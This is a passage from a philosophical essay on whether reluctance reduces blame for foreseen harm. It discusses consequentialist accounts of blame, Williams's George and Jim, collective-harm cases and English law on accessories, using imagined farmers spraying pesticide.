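Parfit later proposed that "wrong" has several senses. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* discusses the proposal with the example of someone who believes he is stealing candy from a baby but is in fact keeping the baby from eating poison. He does not act wrongly in the sense that depends on the facts, but for Parfit he does in another sense. The alternative is to keep one sense of "wrong" and criticise him in other words. We could describe Ahmed either way if his neighbour stayed well.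 The choice of words seems unimportant as long as we agree that he should have waited, which he could only have decided from what he had reason to expect.

### Blame as an act with its own consequences

Moore's defence depends on separating blame from wrongness, and Sidgwick had already shown how a utilitarian could do that. He thought that the only suitable utilitarian meaning of the claim that a person is responsible for a harmful act is that it is right to punish him for it, mainly so that fear of punishment will deter him and others from similar acts. Similarly, a utilitarian should ask how useful it is to praise a quality, which may have little to do with how useful the quality is. Society could hardly do without self-love, for instance, but praising it would be of little use because people already have plenty of it.

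Smart imagines a man who jumps into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and saves a drowning man, who turns out to be Hitler. Smart judges the rescue wrong because the world would have been better off if Hitler had drowned. But he would still praise the rescuer, because we want people to go on saving drowning people, and the next one may be Churchill. In the later book, he adds that a sailor fighting on the right side of a just war may do well to honour a captured enemy submarine commander. Although the commander's skill did only harm, honouring it may inspire the sailor's own crew.

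A. N. Prior, a critic of utilitarianism, cited the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for lack of a horseshoe nail. It seems absurd to hold the blacksmith responsible. Smart replies that the blacksmith's carelessness was very wrong, given its consequences, but hardly blameworthy. He had no reason to think that a kingdom depended on one nail, and blaming him severely might make him so nervous that he shod even more horses badly. If the general had lost the battle by getting drunk, it would be useful to blame him a great deal. Smart dismisses the notion of "the responsibility" as metaphysical nonsense and would replace it with the question "Whom would it be useful to blame?"

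Moore and Smart both consider motives when judging people. Moore thought we should sometimes blame a person less if he did wrong from a motive that is unlikely to lead him to do wrong again, because there is less need to deter him. For Smart, a good motive is one that generally leads to beneficial acts, and a good agent is one who does better than average. Ahmed's hatred of harming people is a good motive by Smart's test if it makes him wait on other days.

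Suppose there will be ten more windy days over the next few years. Waiting will cost £200 on the first, £400 on the second and so on, up to £2,000 on the tenth. The illness is priced at £10,000, so both farmers ought to wait every time. Ahmed, who will give up as much as £1,500 to avoid the harm, will spray on three of the ten days. Brown, who would spray to save £20, will spray on all ten. Blame could therefore prevent more bad conduct in Brown's case.

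But the benefit also depends on how each man responds to blame. If a sharp word from the neighbour would make Ahmed wait on his three days, it would save £11,100 in expected harm after subtracting the cost of the delays. If Brown largely ignored the same sharp word and waited only on the cheapest day, it would save £5,300. On Smart's view there would then be more reason to blame Ahmed, who cares about his neighbour, than Brown, who doesn't. The example is plausible, since people who care about others often mind a reproach most.

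So a consequentialist of this kind can't say in general that reluctance reduces blame. Reluctance may show that a person needs less correction, but it may also show that correction would work. Sometimes a good motive doesn't reduce the need for punishment. Sidgwick notes that we find it necessary to punish rebels and assassins just as much when we know they sincerely wanted to serve God or benefit mankind.

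Sidgwick's test for praise also suggests that we should give Ahmed little credit for his reluctance. Most people need little encouragement to dislike the idea of making a neighbour ill, but far fewer are willing to lose £2,000 to prevent it. If other farmers saw that regret earned milder treatment, they might express more of it without spraying any less.

### Whether usefulness is the right kind of reason

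Suppose Ahmed sells his farm the next day and will never spray again. Only he and his neighbour know what happened, so blaming him would deter nobody. If usefulness were the only reason for blame, he would not be to blame at all, which his sick neighbour would find very strange.

According to Mason, Smart may be right about when to express blame, since expressing it is an act. But his view seems to go wrong about blame as an attitude, because attitudes are more like beliefs. A person should believe there is a tree outside her window because her evidence suggests there is one, whatever the benefits of believing it. Likewise, whether Ahmed is to blame seems to depend on something about Ahmed, rather than on the benefits of blaming him.

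Smart's own recommendations illustrate the gap. He says that many people who call a man wicked have in mind something like a yellow stain on his soul. Smart does not believe in such a stain, but he thinks a utilitarian may use the word with these people because it influences them. If Ahmed discovered that his neighbour had called him wicked for that reason, he could fairly complain that the neighbour was trying to manage him.

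Klampfer, in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, defends the consequentialist account against objections, including the charge that it confuses being responsible with holding someone responsible. Klampfer claims that the account is a serious rival to the view that ties responsibility to desert, but does not claim to have a conclusive argument for it.

A more moderate version, which Mason finds in the work of Manuel Vargas, seems better able to meet the objection. On this version, good consequences justify the general practice of holding people responsible, but they do not settle each verdict within it. A university may set examinations because they make students work, but an examiner should not give a poor essay a high mark because the student needs cheering up. Similarly, the neighbour should judge Ahmed by what he did and how much he cared, even if we have such standards because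 they do good.

Whether reluctance should count in Ahmed's favour would then depend on which standards work best. A standard that gave credit for regret alone would be very easy to satisfy, while one that gave credit for leaving the boundary strip or telephoning a warning would encourage people to protect their neighbours. This seems sensible, and it gives credit for the actions that best show concern. But it also makes what Ahmed deserves depend on how other people respond to incentives. If experience showed that ignoring reluctance altogether made farmers more careful, he would deserve as much blame as Brown.

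Other consequentialists no longer try to explain blame by its usefulness. In *Consequentialism*, Chappell (2024) rejects as a dogma the idea that blameworthiness is only a matter of whether expressing blame would promote value. Chappell argues that someone can be a utilitarian about action and still need other ideas to explain the rest of moral life, and calls the resulting view Fitting Consequentialism. An attitude is fitting, roughly, when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. *Fittingness Objections to Consequentialism* (Chappell, 2017) discusses a line of criticism from Williams to Michael Stocker about what consequentialism implies for the agent's own attitudes.

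In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee questions whether consequentialism works as well for motives and character traits as it does for acts. Some consequentialists apply the theory to everything, even climates and eye colours.

If consequentialists limit their theory to acts, they can say that Ahmed's spraying was just as wrong as Brown's and still agree with Strawson that it showed slightly more regard for the neighbour. This is probably their best way to explain why reluctance might reduce blame, but they then have to give up explaining all of morality by consequences.

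### Blameless wrongdoing

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes another way an act can be wrong without the agent deserving blame. Clare, a consequentialist who loves her child, can save either his life or the lives of several strangers, and she saves him. She believes that this made the outcome much worse and was therefore wrong. But a world in which parents did not love their children like this would be worse still, so it would have been wrong for her to rid herself of that love. Parfit calls her act blameless wrongdoing, and Clare thinks she should feel no remorse.

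One could object that in her case things would have gone better if she had not loved her child, since the strangers would have lived. Clare answers that she had no reason to expect such a choice, and that once it came, she could not have stopped loving her child quickly enough to save them. Sidgwick had made a similar point about very scrupulous people, whose conscientiousness sometimes leads to fanatical cruelty but on the whole does more good than harm.

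If the neighbour risks permanent lung damage, even Dunn ought to wait. But if he sprays to keep a home for his children, he might use Clare's defence. Devotion to one's children is a motive it would usually be wrong to lose, so on Parfit's account he may have acted wrongly without being to blame.

Ahmed's position is different. He sprayed to keep a week's profit, and the world would be no worse if he cared somewhat less about a week's profit. His hatred of the harm may be one of his best motives, but he did not act on it.

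Clare's defence may also excuse too much. Parfit imagines that an enemy threatens to kill his children unless he lets the enemy film him in an obscene act. He ought to agree. The enemy can then threaten to wreck his career by releasing the film, and Parfit supposes that he will give in and help with minor crimes to protect his career. He could cure himself of this weakness by giving it up, but the enemy will kill the children if he does.

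Parfit uses the case to show that an act can be wrong even when it comes from a disposition that one ought to keep. But the man who helps with the crimes seems to have the same defence as Clare, since he too acts on a disposition that it would be wrong to lose. Yet most people would blame him at least a little for choosing his career over honesty. Clare may be excused because her love for her child is admirable, but that explanation is closer to Strawson's theory than to a consequentialist one.

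Parfit also applies consequentialism to blame. On his view, people should blame others, and feel remorse, when this would make the outcome better. Since blame may lose its force if people use it too often, he suggests that perhaps we should blame people only for acts they believe will make the outcome *much* worse. If waiting cost £5,000, spraying would be worse by only £500 on our figures, so the neighbour might do better not to blame either Brown or Ahmed.

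Mason (2002) argues in *Against Blameless Wrongdoing* that consequentialists can't separate acts from motives in the way Parfit needs. She says that an act, in the sense that matters to consequentialists, includes all its motives and side effects. If she is right, Clare can't call her love right and the rescue that came from it wrong. Ahmed's reluctant spraying would also be a different act from Brown's indifferent spraying, though no less dangerous.

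### Equal responsibility for intended and foreseen harm

Helga Kuhse, who wrote about the ethics of ending life in medicine, defended a claim very like Sidgwick's. As Oakley and Cocking quote her, people are responsible for consequences because they bring them about "voluntarily and deliberately". On her view, it makes no difference whether a consequence is a means or a foreseen side effect, because either way the agent freely chose a state of affairs that included it over another that did not. A doctor who gives a fatal dose to end her patient's pain and a doctor who gives it to end his life have both chosen that the patient will die sooner.

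Kuhse's argument is better for not relying on Sidgwick's broad definition of intention. But "equally responsible" can mean that both doctors must answer for the death or that they are equally to blame for it. Her argument supports the first claim. It supports the second only if blame depends solely on the choice between outcomes, which she would need to argue separately.

People can accept the first claim without being consequentialists. Oakley and Cocking also quote an article on double effect by Suzanne Uniacke, who rejects pleas like Ahmed's as plainly as any consequentialist has. She finds it implausible that we are less responsible for an evil we deliberately bring about because "we felt no desire for it". She adds that it makes no difference if the evil was an unavoidable result of something we thought right or more important.

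Oakley and Cocking argue that even if people are just as responsible for harm they foresee as for harm they intend, it does not follow that there is no moral difference between the two kinds of act. Consequentialists who argue for equal responsibility often draw that conclusion. A sane adult who steals a bicycle and one who burns down a house are both fully responsible for what they did, but they did not do equally bad things. In the same way, the terror bomber and the tactical bomber could be equally responsible for the same number of deaths, although the terror bomber did something worse.

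This objection seems correct. Consequentialists can still say that the two raids are equally wrong because their results are the same. But that only applies their theory to the case, and gives anyone who doubts the theory no reason to agree. The argument from responsibility was attractive because it seemed to start from premises that both sides accept.

Some consequentialists accept that a person who aims at harm may be worse than one who merely foresees it, even though the act is no worse. Oakley and Cocking argue that these consequentialists cannot consistently hold this view, and that it would completely cut important conceptual connections between judging acts and judging agents.

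The charge is fair against Smart. He thinks very wrong acts are usually very blameworthy, but only because of what blame happens to achieve. The charge is less fair against Parfit, who keeps the link between wrongdoing and blame except in special cases like Clare's. Nearly everyone has to allow some separation between wrongness and blame, since excuses depend on it.

Even if Oakley and Cocking are entirely right that aiming at harm differs morally from foreseeing it, this helps Ahmed very little, because none of our three farmers aimed at the illness.

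### What critics of consequentialism say about risk

Many people reject consequentialism because it lets gains to some people outweigh serious harm to others. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, asks what they would replace it with. She considers only useful activities, such as driving, that unavoidably result in undesired harm to others. Nearly everyone who imposes such a risk would prefer that nobody got hurt.

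The usual non-consequentialist answer is that conduct is impermissible if it seriously harms other people and breaches a duty of care to them. Fried objects that this standard has no content until we know how much care the duty requires. She argues that most writers either postpone that question or give an answer that amounts to weighing costs against benefits. They do explain when someone should pay for the harm he has caused, but that is a separate question, as the Louisiana case showed.

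Fried argues that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the event, and she traces part of the trouble to treating them as different kinds. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines playing Russian roulette on someone who never finds out. The gun has one bullet in six chambers and does not go off. Thomson thinks it is not obvious that she has infringed any right of his. Fried replies that nobody can use a theory to decide how to act if its verdict depends on the actual result. If it is permissible to drive down a street at 25 miles an hour, it can't become wrong to have done so because somebody was hurt. A standard of conduct has to be based on the results a person can expect beforehand.

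This argument works just as well against Moore, who also has to wait for the result before he can say whether an act was right. It therefore supports only those consequentialists who judge acts by their expected results.

Fried's criticism is strong against the principle of double effect in the farmer's case. Only the principle's demand for a proportionate reason counted against him, and we tested that with the same calculation a consequentialist would use. The two theories differ on the farmer who covets the land, but their methods for judging Ahmed are much the same.

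However, Fried makes her case easier by defining aggregation broadly. She includes any rule that adds up expected gains and losses across people, even one that gives extra weight to those who are worst off. Such weights can reverse the result. Suppose a new pesticide saves a million shoppers £1 each but makes fifty farm workers ill, costing them £10,000 each. A simple sum favours the pesticide by £500,000. Someone who counted each pound lost by a worker as much as three saved by shoppers would ban it.

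A critic of consequentialism could compare people's losses one at a time instead of adding them up. If 5,000 workers each have a 1% chance of the illness, each stands to lose £100 on average, while no shopper stands to lose more than £1 from a ban, so the critic would ban the pesticide to spare whoever has the most to lose. This rule is definite and uses expected results. In the farmer's case it leads to the same judgement as consequentialism, because the neighbour's £5,500 of extra risk is greater than the farmer's £2,000.

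But the rule can give absurd results when large numbers of people are affected. It would impose a loss of £100 on each of a million people to spare one other person an expected loss of £101. Fried doubts that anyone will find a workable alternative to aggregation, and this rule does not remove that doubt.

Her argument is about which risks the state should permit, so someone could accept all of it and still blame Ahmed less than Brown. An official setting a maximum wind speed for spraying needs to know how far the drift travels, how ill it makes people and what a week's delay costs, but not whether most farmers would be sorry about the harm.

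## Harm that comes about through another person's choice

In the earlier example, only the wind came between what the farmers did and their neighbour's illness. In many other cases, another person's decision comes in between, and someone who disliked the harm can then add that he wasn't the one who did it.

Suppose Crane, the farmer who covets his neighbour's land, plans to spray in a high wind to damage the neighbour's lungs. He offers to call it off if Hobbs will burn down another farmer's barn. Hobbs refuses, and Crane sprays. Ives, who keeps the farm shop, has sold Crane the spray at a £50 profit, thinking Crane would probably use it on the neighbour. Judd takes £200 to drive the tractor. Hobbs, Ives and Judd all hate the idea, and Crane acts freely. But Hobbs only declines to commit a crime, while Ives supplies the spray and Judd helps Crane use it.

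### George and Jim

In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams objects that consequentialism makes people responsible for too much. If all that ultimately matters is which states of affairs come about, it makes no difference whether a harm results from my own action or from someone else's decision. Williams concludes that consequentialists must hold people just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about. He calls this negative responsibility.

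In one of his two examples, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to somebody without scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

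In the other example, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he finds twenty villagers tied up against a wall. A captain is about to have them shot as a warning to protesters. He offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers are begging him to accept.

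Williams thinks utilitarians must say that George should obviously take the job and that Jim should obviously shoot. He thinks many people would doubt that this could be the right answer for George. He says only that someone who came to agree that Jim should shoot might still not find it obvious. In his view, utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do ourselves.

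If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it. Williams accepts that this may make Jim responsible in some sense. But Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". The captain and Pedro have a plan of their own, and Jim's refusal merely leaves them free to carry it out.

Consequentialists can reply that this is compatible with their view. Williams says in a footnote that he is using "responsibility" in a fairly modest sense, which depends only on a person's ability to reflect on what he ought to do and decide. Jim is plainly responsible in that sense for whether twenty people die, and Williams finds it hard to imagine anyone thinking it none of Jim's business. But Jim could be responsible in this sense without being as much to blame for the deaths as the captain. On Smart's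 view of blame, we would ask whom it is useful to blame, and the captain seems a much better candidate.

According to *Preliminary objection to Williams*, John Harris and Nancy Davis replied that negative responsibility is not itself the problem, because we naturally think we should try to stop people from doing evil. This seems right. If the captain had asked Jim for his watch rather than asking him to kill a villager, nobody would defend a refusal by saying that the deaths were Pedro's doing. Jim's choice is hard because he can save the villagers only by killing one of them.

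Some utilitarians would call Jim's reluctance self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams replies that this charge assumes what it needs to prove. If Jim's horror is only an unpleasant experience, it counts for little against nineteen lives. But Jim may be horrified because he thinks killing the man would be wrong, and telling him how little his discomfort matters does not show that he is mistaken. The same is true of Ahmed, who hated the thought of making his neighbour ill. If his hatred was just an unpleasant feeling, a pill could have cured it. If it expressed the thought that he ought not to spray, he needed to wait, whereas Jim at least acts on his horror if he refuses.

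*What Pedro could do* (Woodard, 2007) contrasts two diagnoses of what act utilitarians get wrong about the case. One is that they fail to appreciate the importance of what Jim does. The other, as the title suggests, is that what Pedro could do may also matter. Nobody would die if both Jim and Pedro refused, so one could argue that Jim should do his part by refusing and leave the rest to Pedro. However, Jim has every reason to think that Pedro will shoot, and the villagers themselves want Jim to accept, so he probably should. If he couldn't bring himself to do it, it would still be very harsh to blame him for twenty deaths.

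### Refusing to do wrong

Sophie Grace Chappell (not the Chappell who defends Fitting Consequentialism) gives a historical example in *What have I done?* (2013). Sir Thomas More resisted Henry VIII over the king's divorce from Catherine of Aragon, knowing that this would very probably leave his wife without a husband and his children without a father. In Robert Bolt's play about him, his wife Alice accuses him of doing this to them. Chappell thinks Alice would be right if consequentialism were true, and so would a terrorist who killed his hostages and said that the authorities had left him no alternative by refusing to pay a ransom.

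Chappell uses a version of double effect to resist this conclusion. In this version, what a person has intentionally done depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing it, and neither a private speech nor a list of foreseen results can settle it. By that standard, the king took More from his family, and the terrorist killed the hostages.

This is a sensible account of who did what, but More may still have to answer for the loss he foresaw. He has a good answer, much like that of Anscombe's man who goes to prison rather than do something disgraceful. If More could have saved his life by staying quiet, without violating his conscience, but had spoken out from vanity, Alice would have had a fair complaint against him even though the king killed him.

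Consequentialists can also defend many refusals of this kind. A government that pays ransoms encourages more kidnapping, and if Hobbs gives in, Crane may make further demands of him. Chappell also mentions the reply that our negative responsibility is unlimited but we would do better not to believe that it is. More's family might find this reply strange, since it implies that Alice's accusation was true and that More was wise not to believe it.

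Hobbs is harder to judge than More. If the barn is an empty shed worth £500, perhaps he should burn it down to save the neighbour's lungs, and pay the owner afterwards. But even if he is too scrupulous about the barn, he has not joined in Crane's plan. He would be much more clearly to blame if he refused and then went to bed without telephoning the neighbour or the police, because Crane's free choice doesn't excuse him from giving a warning when he could do so without sacrificing anything.

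### Supplying the means

English courts have had to decide how far helpers are guilty of other people's crimes. An accessory is someone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime. Hughes and Toulson (2016) explain in *R v Jogee* that, under an Act of 1861, a court can try and punish an accessory as if he had committed the crime himself. For example, a man who keeps watch outside a bank during a robbery is as guilty of it as the man who goes in with a shotgun.

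A person can be an accessory to a crime without wanting it to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator employed by the Board found that a lorry was overloaded. He told the driver, but still gave him a ticket and let him drive away. The Board appealed against its conviction for aiding and abetting the driver's offence, and lost. Justice Devlin compared the case to that of a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder. The seller can be an accessory even if he does not care whether the victim lives or dies and is "interested only in the cash profit".

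Devlin's seller is like Brown, who does not care about his neighbour. Ives is more like Ahmed, but his dislike of the harm doesn't seem to help him. Devlin's test is whether the supplier provided something essential to the crime "knowingly and with intent to aid". If indifference to the victim is compatible with an intent to aid, it is hard to see why regret would not be.

However, the law seems to use "intent" more broadly here than we have. Ives would not think his action had failed if nobody fell ill, so by our test he does not intend the illness. He doesn't even intend to help Crane cause it, since he would be just as content with his £50 if Crane left the spray in a shed. He knows he is helping and goes ahead for the money. Calling this an intent to aid is a little like Sidgwick's broad use of the word, though it applies only to the help and not to the harm that follows. His case is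 a reason to blame people for help they knowingly give, whatever we call their state of mind.

Someone who helps with a crime unknowingly has a much better defence than someone who helps reluctantly. Hughes and Toulson describe a case from 1950 in which a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. Magistrates convicted two of his solicitors of helping him, but a higher court quashed the convictions because neither solicitor knew about the extra payment. A helper needn't know every detail to be guilty, however. Maxwell, a member of a terrorist group, guided a car to a country inn knowing that the men in it planned a violent attack. He was guilty even though he did not know that they would use a bomb.

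Unlike Devlin's gun seller, Ives can argue that people buy weedkiller to kill weeds and that Crane may have a field full of them. A shopkeeper can't question every customer, and it would be unreasonable to expect Ives to refuse the sale if he had only a vague suspicion. But he thought Crane would probably use the spray on the neighbour. He could have asked a question, delayed the order until the wind dropped or warned the neighbour.

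Gamble also helps to distinguish Ives from Hobbs. Justice Slade said that passively accepting a crime is enough for guilt only when someone is present and has the power to control the offender. Hobbs had no such power over Crane. Devlin added that selling a murderer his gun does not in itself make the seller liable in tort, the law under which victims claim compensation. A seller could therefore be guilty of murder even though the sale alone did not make him owe the victim's family anything. Gary, the Louisiana rice grower, owed compensation without being guilty of a crime.

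### Taking part in the plan

Judd's plea that he hated what he was doing closely resembles a point the House of Lords considered in *Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (1975). In January 1972, members of the IRA told Lynch to drive them to a place in Belfast. He knew one of them by reputation and believed they would kill him if he refused, according to LawTeacher's *DPP for Northern Ireland v Lynch* (2018).

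If the jury found that Lynch knew of a murderous plan and intentionally drove the car to carry it out, he could be an accessory "even though he regretted the plan or indeed was horrified by it". He would have intended to help, however reluctant he was. The judgment contains no claim that a horrified driver is as bad as an eager one.

Lynch, however, faced a threat to his life. The House of Lords held that someone who helped a murderer could plead duress, meaning he had acted under a serious threat, though the murderer himself could not. Roach (2016) explains in *Murder and the defence of duress* that the Lords overruled this decision in 1987 and denied the defence to both. That seems too harsh as a judgment of blame. A driver who reasonably believes he will die if he refuses has a much better excuse than Judd, who was free to refuse and took £200.

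Anyone who knew the plan and watched Judd line up the tractor with the wind would say that he was helping to poison someone, even though he could say, like Anscombe's man at the pump, that he was only doing his job.

Judd could also argue that the final decision was Crane's. In *Regina v Bryce* (2004), the prosecution said that Bryce had driven a killer and his gun to a caravan near the victim's home. The killer was still undecided at the time, and a later visit from the man behind the plot strengthened his resolve. The Court of Appeal held that this did not clear Bryce. It seems right that a helper who gives someone the means to commit a crime can't excuse himself on the ground that the other person had yet to decide whether to commit it.

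Helpers can sometimes escape guilt by withdrawing. Hughes and Toulson describe a case from 1672 in which three men rode out to commit highway robbery and one turned off along another road. The other two committed a robbery later that day, about three miles from where he had left them, and he was not guilty of it. More recent courts have often asked for more. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, a jury may consider what help the person had given, how close the crime was and what he did to withdraw. In a murder case from 1993, a man who had joined the scheme stayed away on the day, but the court held that this did not make it clear to the others that he had pulled out.

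The courts look for disapproval that changes what a person does, and the neighbour should do the same. Judd would have had a good claim to have withdrawn if he had stopped the tractor at the gate and told Crane to find another driver, but no claim if he had only wished he were somewhere else as he drove across the field.

### Foreseeing what the other person might do

Suppose Judd is helping Crane commit a crime and realises that Crane might attack a neighbour who comes out to complain. From 1984 until 2016, English courts held that when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another along the way, the other person was also guilty of the second crime if he had foreseen that it might happen.

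Jogee's case ended this rule. He and a friend, Hirsi, had spent an evening in Leicester drinking and taking drugs. In the early hours they went to a woman's house, where Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and faced her partner in the hallway. Jogee stood outside, striking a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement. Hirsi stabbed the man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack by encouraging Hirsi and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

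Hughes and Toulson, writing for the Supreme Court, held that it was a mistake to equate foresight with intent to assist. Foresight is evidence from which a jury may infer that intent, and it may be strong evidence. They found it strange that the old rule required less of the helper than of the killer, who had to intend at least serious injury. They still considered Jogee guilty of at least manslaughter, because he had joined a violent confrontation that plainly risked some harm.

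Even so, reluctance is not a defence. According to the same judgment, judges will sometimes need to remind juries of "the difference between intention and desire". Armed bank robbers no doubt hope that they won't have to use their guns, but a jury may infer that they all intended to shoot if they met resistance. Someone may also give a criminal a weapon to help him commit a crime and have "no further interest" in whether he uses it. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the helper must intend to assist, but need not intend the harm.

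Stark notes in *The Demise of “Parasitic Accessorial Liability”* that some passages of the judgment suggest instead that a helper must share the state of mind that the crime requires. Under this stricter rule, Devlin's gun seller might not be guilty of murder, since he doesn't care whether anyone dies. Stark prefers the rule that an intention to help is enough, and cites Gamble in support.

Stark also disputes the court's claim that it was correcting a recent error. In a case from 1556, a group went out to rob and fight a man named Mansell, and one of them threw a stone that killed Mansell's sister. Half the judges thought the whole group guilty of murder because the killing was connected with the group's unlawful purpose, though the group had apparently not meant to kill anybody. Their reasoning is very similar to Anscombe's rule that a man is responsible for all the bad consequences of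 his bad actions. If Stark is right, some form of liability for a partner's further crimes is centuries old, and the foresight rule of 1984 was fairly lenient by comparison.

This makes the judgment weaker evidence of what lawyers have always believed, but its reasoning does not depend on the history. A man who expects his partner to lose his temper isn't necessarily helping him to do so. If Judd only drives the tractor, privately fearing that Crane will hit the neighbour, it would be odd to conclude that he is assisting an assault. He can still be to blame for bringing a violent man to someone's gate, though less than if he had helped with the violence. Parliament made a similar distinction in 2007. A person who helps with a crime, believing that it will happen, can be guilty of a separate offence even if he did not intend to help, unless he acted reasonably.

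### Someone else would have done it

Ives could say that if he had turned Crane away, Crane would have bought the spray in the next town. Such claims are often less certain than they sound. Suppose the neighbour has a 60% chance of falling ill if Crane buys the spray, and Crane has an 80% chance of finding another seller. If Ives refuses, the risk falls to 48%. If permanent lung damage is valued at £100,000, that 12-point reduction is worth £12,000, against Ives's profit of £50. Even if Crane had a 99% chance of finding another seller, refusing would still be worth £600 to the neighbour.

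If another sale is certain, the arithmetic gives Ives no reason to refuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would then give him a score of zero, as it did the poisoner Jones, whose victim would have died anyway. But suppose the village has two shops and each owner knows the other would sell. Each could use the other as his excuse, and it is hard to accept that neither would then be to blame for supplying Crane, even though together they could have stopped him.

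The courts also reject the excuse. Hughes and Toulson say that once the prosecution has proved that someone helped or encouraged a crime, it need not prove that this affected the outcome, partly because such an effect would often be impossible to prove. A philosopher doesn't have that problem, because they can stipulate whether the help had an effect. The rule is therefore only modest support for blaming Ives in the imaginary case where another sale is certain.

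A better reason for blaming him is that the excuse doesn't explain why he didn't warn the neighbour, which he could have done even if he could do nothing to keep the spray from Crane. He may have kept quiet because he didn't want to lose a customer.

George has a stronger argument, because his replacement would do more harm than he would. That could justify taking the job, but only if he slows the research down. If he has become the laboratory's most productive chemist after five years, his opposition to the weapons will have helped nobody. He could show that opposition by leaving as soon as he found other work.

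In *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, Lichtenberg thinks Williams's central point helps explain why people feel they should refuse to do harm even when refusing changes nothing. But she objects that Williams draws too sharp a line between what we do and what we fail to prevent. Someone can say that he answers only for how he lives his own life and still think it would be unconscionable not to give away a tenth of his income. If so, George could not prove his integrity just by staying out of the laboratory.

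### My share made no difference

Lichtenberg reports that more than 300,000 people in England boycotted sugar in the early 1790s to try to abolish the slave trade. Each of them could have reasoned that a few spoonfuls would make no difference. People can reason the same way today about driving a car or buying a shirt made in a sweatshop.

Lichtenberg treats the car and the shirt differently. Burning a little fuel does damage only in combination with what millions of other people do. But each theft or act of exploitation behind the shirt is wrong in itself, so a buyer may want no part in it, whatever other people buy. Even so, the buyer is less to blame than George would be for his research, partly because far more people contribute to the harm and each contributes far less. The buyer is also less responsible than the owner of the sweatshop.

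Suppose a hundred farmers live upwind of a village. If sixty or more of them spray on the same day, the drift will make two hundred villagers ill, a harm of £10,000 to each villager and £2 million in total. If fewer than sixty spray, nobody falls ill. Waiting to spray costs each farmer £2,000. All hundred spray, and each says truthfully that the villagers would have fallen ill even if he had not sprayed.

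Whether this is a good excuse depends partly on what he knew beforehand. If he had no idea how many of the other ninety-nine would spray, and thought every number equally likely, there was a 1% chance that exactly fifty-nine would and that his spraying would make the difference. One per cent of £2 million is £20,000, ten times what he saved by spraying. But if he was certain that all the others would spray, this argument gives him no reason to wait.

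Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that the hundredth farmer can still have a reason not to spray, because an act can make an outcome "more secure", meaning closer to happening or further from not happening, even if it would have happened anyway. When ninety-nine farmers spray, forty of them would have to change their minds to save the village. When the hundredth joins in, forty-one would. Gunnemyr also denies that a cause must make a difference to whether its effect occurs. This is plausible, since it was still Jones's poison that killed his victim.

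It is less clear why the extra security should matter to the villagers. If there is a real chance that forty farmers will change their minds, it matters because one more sprayer might then determine whether the harm occurs. Otherwise, the villagers are no worse off with a hundred sprayers than with ninety-nine. Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, offers a different reason to wait, which is that people are responsible for avoiding causal contributions to harm even when they can't change the outcome.

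Lichtenberg argues from fairness that nobody can reasonably claim a right to spray whenever he likes if everyone doing the same would ruin the village. If fifty-nine can spray safely, the farmers could take turns, and someone who sprays out of turn takes more than his share. This explains why spraying out of turn is wrong when the others are keeping to a rota. It is less convincing when nobody else is waiting to spray, since the farmer would then give up £2,000 for the sake of fairness without benefiting anyone.

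If waiting would be futile, the farmer could help the villagers more by spraying and spending the £2,000 on getting some of them out of the village for the day. Lichtenberg similarly thinks that $100 given to an effective charity is more likely to make a difference than $100 worth of restraint. She adds that someone who has contributed to a harm has an extra reason to relieve it. So even then, a farmer who sprays with the others and keeps the money has not done all he could.

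On Gunnemyr's account, someone is to blame for an outcome if and only if a poor quality of will towards it was one of its causes. That would make Brown partly to blame for the villagers' illness, because his indifference to it is part of why he sprayed. It might clear a farmer who sprayed only because waiting was useless and who did everything else he could for the village. The account covers whether a person is to blame, and *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) distinguishes this from how much they are to blame. It would be absurd to blame each of a hundred farmers as severely as one man who made two hundred people ill by himself.

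Ahmed could say that he hates what the drift does to the village but that waiting alone is pointless. His response to a proposed rota would be a fairly good test of whether he means it. Only forty-one farmers need to wait on any one day, at a total cost of £82,000, or £820 each if all the farmers share it equally. Lichtenberg points out that acting together often makes it easier to do the right thing, because people no longer have to work out for themselves what is harmful or make sacrifices that achieve nothing. If the farmers meet to discuss the rota and Ahmed votes against it, he can no longer say that he sprayed only because everyone else was going to.

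## How criminal law treats results the offender did not want

Criminal courts often hear a plea like Ahmed's, usually from people accused of murder who say they never wanted anyone to die. The prosecution may well believe them, but the court still has to decide what crime they committed. We consider only people who cause the harm themselves, not accessories.

Suppose the neighbour's lungs are so weak that the drift has a 60% chance of killing him, and he dies. In England and Wales, murder means unlawfully killing someone with intent to kill or cause really serious harm. *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation summary from the Law Commission, which recommends changes in the law, adds that judges must give every murderer a life sentence. Crane, who sprayed in order to damage his neighbour's lungs, is a murderer even if he hoped the man would live. Ahmed, Brown and Clark did not aim to cause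 any harm, so they are murderers only if knowing that a death is likely can count as intending it.

### From Hyam to Woollin

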